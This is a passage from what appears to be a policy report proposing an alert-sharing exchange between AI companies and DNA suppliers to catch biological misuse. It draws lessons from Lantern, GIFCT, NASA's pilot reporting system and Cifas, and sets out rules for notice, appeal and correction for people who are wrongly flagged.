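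In the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses that Meta used to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. By the end of 2023, members had uploaded about 768,000 signals and acted against about 31,000 accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's own reports. In 2024 they added only about 296,000 signals but acted against about 102,000 accounts.

Closing an account may protect a child, but the user may open another. Members might have found some of the accounts without Lantern. To measure how much harm Lantern has prevented, the Tech Coalition would have to trace cases through the police, who may not be able to share the outcome. Even so, Lantern shows that competing companies can exchange information about suspected people and act on it. However, abuse material is usually much easier to recognise than a dangerous intention behind a question about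 a virus.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shares digital fingerprints of terrorist images, videos and documents. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and it later became a separate non-profit, though technology companies still fund it and run its operating board. At the end of 2022, its database held about 2.1 million fingerprints of roughly 370,000 items. The number of fingerprints is larger partly because the database stores several per item.

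When content matches a fingerprint in the database, each company decides for itself whether to remove it, so a news report about an attack might remain on one site and disappear from another. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, companies used the database to share fingerprints of more than 800 different versions of the video. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first day, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. But it did not show how many removals depended on other companies' fingerprints, and nobody knows how many people the removals kept from being radicalised.

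Human rights groups have criticised the database because outsiders can't inspect it. Videos of atrocities can look like propaganda, and a single bad entry may lead several companies to delete evidence of a war crime. In 2022, adult performers alleged in a lawsuit that somebody had entered their material in the database as terrorist content to reduce their audience. The companies they sued denied it, and GIFCT said it had found no evidence. The performers had no simple way to check, because they could not search the database for their material.

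### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over as a neutral third party in 1976. The FAA still pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System.

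A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a strip that carries the sender's name. NASA's analysts may call with questions, then return the strip as proof of the report and remove identifying details from the rest. They alert those who can fix urgent hazards and add other reports to a public database. If the sender reports within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents.

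NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Its alerts have led to corrected charts, procedures and equipment. Better aircraft, training and collision-warning systems have also helped make American airline flying far safer since 1976, so nobody can tell how many crashes the reports prevented. The number of reports doesn't show how often a hazard occurs, because people choose what to report.

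The aviation system suits an AI developer that wants to report its own failure, which is how SAFE would use it. It is a poorer model for an alert about a customer. Pilots choose to report their own mistakes and get protection in return, but the man with the payment card did not choose to take part, and permanently deleting his name would defeat the purpose of the alert.

### Rules for people and firms wrongly flagged

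Fraud prevention offers a better model for correcting alerts about people. Banks and other companies share records of suspected fraud through Cifas, a British non-profit. To file a record, a member needs evidence strong enough to support a report to the police. The record can last up to six years. Someone who disputes it can complain to the member, then to Cifas, and in many cases to the public ombudsman for financial services.

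An exchange for AI and biology would have to share weaker suspicions, because waiting for that much evidence could make an alert useless. Stricter limits on what recipients may do could compensate for the weaker evidence:

- **Evidence.** A recipient may review an account or delay an order because of an alert. Before it closes the account or refuses the customer, a person must examine evidence beyond the alert and record which of the company's rules the customer broke or which check they failed.
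- **Notice.** The company tells the customer when it closes an account or refuses an order, and the exchange tells anyone whose alert it withdraws. Both do so within 30 days and explain how to reply. Only an independent reviewer can allow a longer delay.
- **Appeal.** The customer first asks the company to reconsider. A panel that includes a biologist from outside the member companies then decides within ten working days, or within two if a delay would ruin an experiment.
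- **Expiry.** A low-confidence alert lapses after 30 days. A member needs new evidence to renew it, and another member's reaction to the same alert doesn't count.
- **Correction.** Every recipient of a withdrawn alert confirms within five working days what it has undone, and passes the withdrawal to anyone with whom it shared the alert.

The last rule matters because companies make mistakes. Suppose an alert went to six AI developers and 30 DNA suppliers, and each has a 95% chance of correcting its records without a reminder. The chance that all 36 do so is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%, so an innocent customer would probably remain under suspicion at one or more of them.

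Firms need the same rights, sometimes with shorter deadlines. If an alert about a start-up laboratory leads three suppliers to delay its orders, the laboratory could miss a deadline with an investor before anyone explains what happened. If the alert also leaks, a private correction won't restore its reputation, so the exchange should offer to confirm publicly that it has withdrawn the alert.

### A virologist and an attacker

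Suppose a virologist at a university asks two AI services how a virus enters cells. Both companies flag her with low confidence, and the exchange matches the flags. An analyst sees that both result from the same ordinary research, so the second adds little evidence. He asks both companies whether they have verified her employer. One has, and the exchange withdraws the alerts before any DNA supplier sees them. She receives a notice, and her accounts remain open.

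If the alert had already reached a supplier, she might have suffered a day's delay and some embarrassment, but not a refusal.

She might also set off a third company's detector the following month. To avoid repeating the whole process, the exchange could, with her consent, keep a protected record that it had cleared her. This record should expire after a year and lower the priority of weak alerts without blocking strong ones. An exchange could wrongly suspect someone or wrongly clear them, and the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters illustrates both risks. The US attorney general publicly called the biologist Steven Hatfill a "person of interest", and the government later cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. Ivins, who died before any trial, was the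 kind of trusted expert an exchange might have cleared.

Notifying a suspect is more dangerous if he really is planning an attack. Suppose a man has told an AI company's model that he wants to poison people, and a supplier finds that the laboratory on his order doesn't exist. If either company explains why it is suspicious, he may destroy evidence or return under another name. Both companies should therefore report him to the police, and the supplier should withhold the material. The supplier can truthfully tell him that it hasn't finished checking his order.

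An independent reviewer could allow companies to delay notice for 60 days and renew the delay only if the investigation is still active. Without this limit, companies might treat every case as too sensitive for notice. The exchange should publish how many delays its members requested and how many the reviewer refused.

The man could also ask the exchange whether it has a record about him. If it told innocent people no but declined to answer suspects, a refusal would warn him that he was a suspect. Under European law on police data, when the police can't safely answer someone, a data-protection authority can check the records on that person's behalf and say only that it has made the necessary checks. An exchange's reviewer could similarly correct any errors and then give the same reply to everyone who asks.

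Such secrecy should not last indefinitely. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court ruled against the US government's procedure for people on its no-fly list, which did not tell them whether they were on it or why. An innocent traveller could not rebut evidence he had never heard about. The constitutional rule applies to governments, not to a purely private exchange, but the practical problem is the same. The suspected poisoner should receive the notice once the investigation ends, even if the police did not charge him.

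### Who is left out

An exchange limited to large companies would miss many useful sources of information. A small DNA supplier may be the next to receive an order that the large suppliers refused. A university biosafety officer may know whether a researcher has approval for the work she describes. A foreign AI developer may have the same customer as an American one.

Even a free exchange can exclude small organisations. AIS sent its indicators in STIX, the machine-readable format, and the 2022 audit found that smaller agencies and companies lacked the staff and resources to submit theirs that way. They could email a written report, but converting it to STIX was too difficult. An exchange for AI and biology should accept a short web form and have its own staff convert the answers. It could also provide a shared reviewer for suppliers that receive only one or two suspicious orders a year.

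Universities pose a different problem because they employ many of the people under suspicion. If the exchange tells a university about a low-confidence alert, a department head may hold it against a researcher who did nothing wrong. The exchange should send questions about these alerts only to a named biosafety officer, who may confirm that the research was approved but may not use the alert in employment decisions.

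Wider membership weakens confidentiality if every member receives every alert, and it may also change what members are willing to contribute. Some US agencies that shared indicators through AIS did not want foreign participants to receive them, and others preferred the federal collection to the public one. An exchange that admitted 200 members to a single channel might keep its old members but get fewer sensitive alerts from them.

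The exchange could instead give members different kinds of access:

| Level | Likely members | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Companies with audited security and staff on call at all hours | Detailed alerts that concern their own systems or customers |
| Query | Small suppliers, university biosafety officers and vetted foreign firms | An answer about one unresolved order or person |
| Finished products | Any verified developer or supplier | Tests, filters and general warnings |

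Members at all three levels would have to prove their identity, name a contact who can act on a withdrawal, and agree to the rules on handling wrongly flagged people. The exchange would suspend a member that failed to correct its records or used an alert commercially. Members with full access would also have to pass a security audit every year.

A small supplier at the query level that checks ten customers a year can leak at most ten answers a year, so it would never hold a list worth stealing. A foreign firm could also query the exchange if its local law does not force it to hand the answers to its government. If the law does require that, the exchange could still send the firm finished intelligence products and ask police in the two countries to handle urgent cases.

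The volunteer coalition's experience suggests that most small members would contribute little, but a supplier needs to contribute only once to be useful. In the invented case, the third signal came from a single order from a new customer. If he had chosen a supplier outside the exchange, that supplier would not have received the AI companies' alerts.
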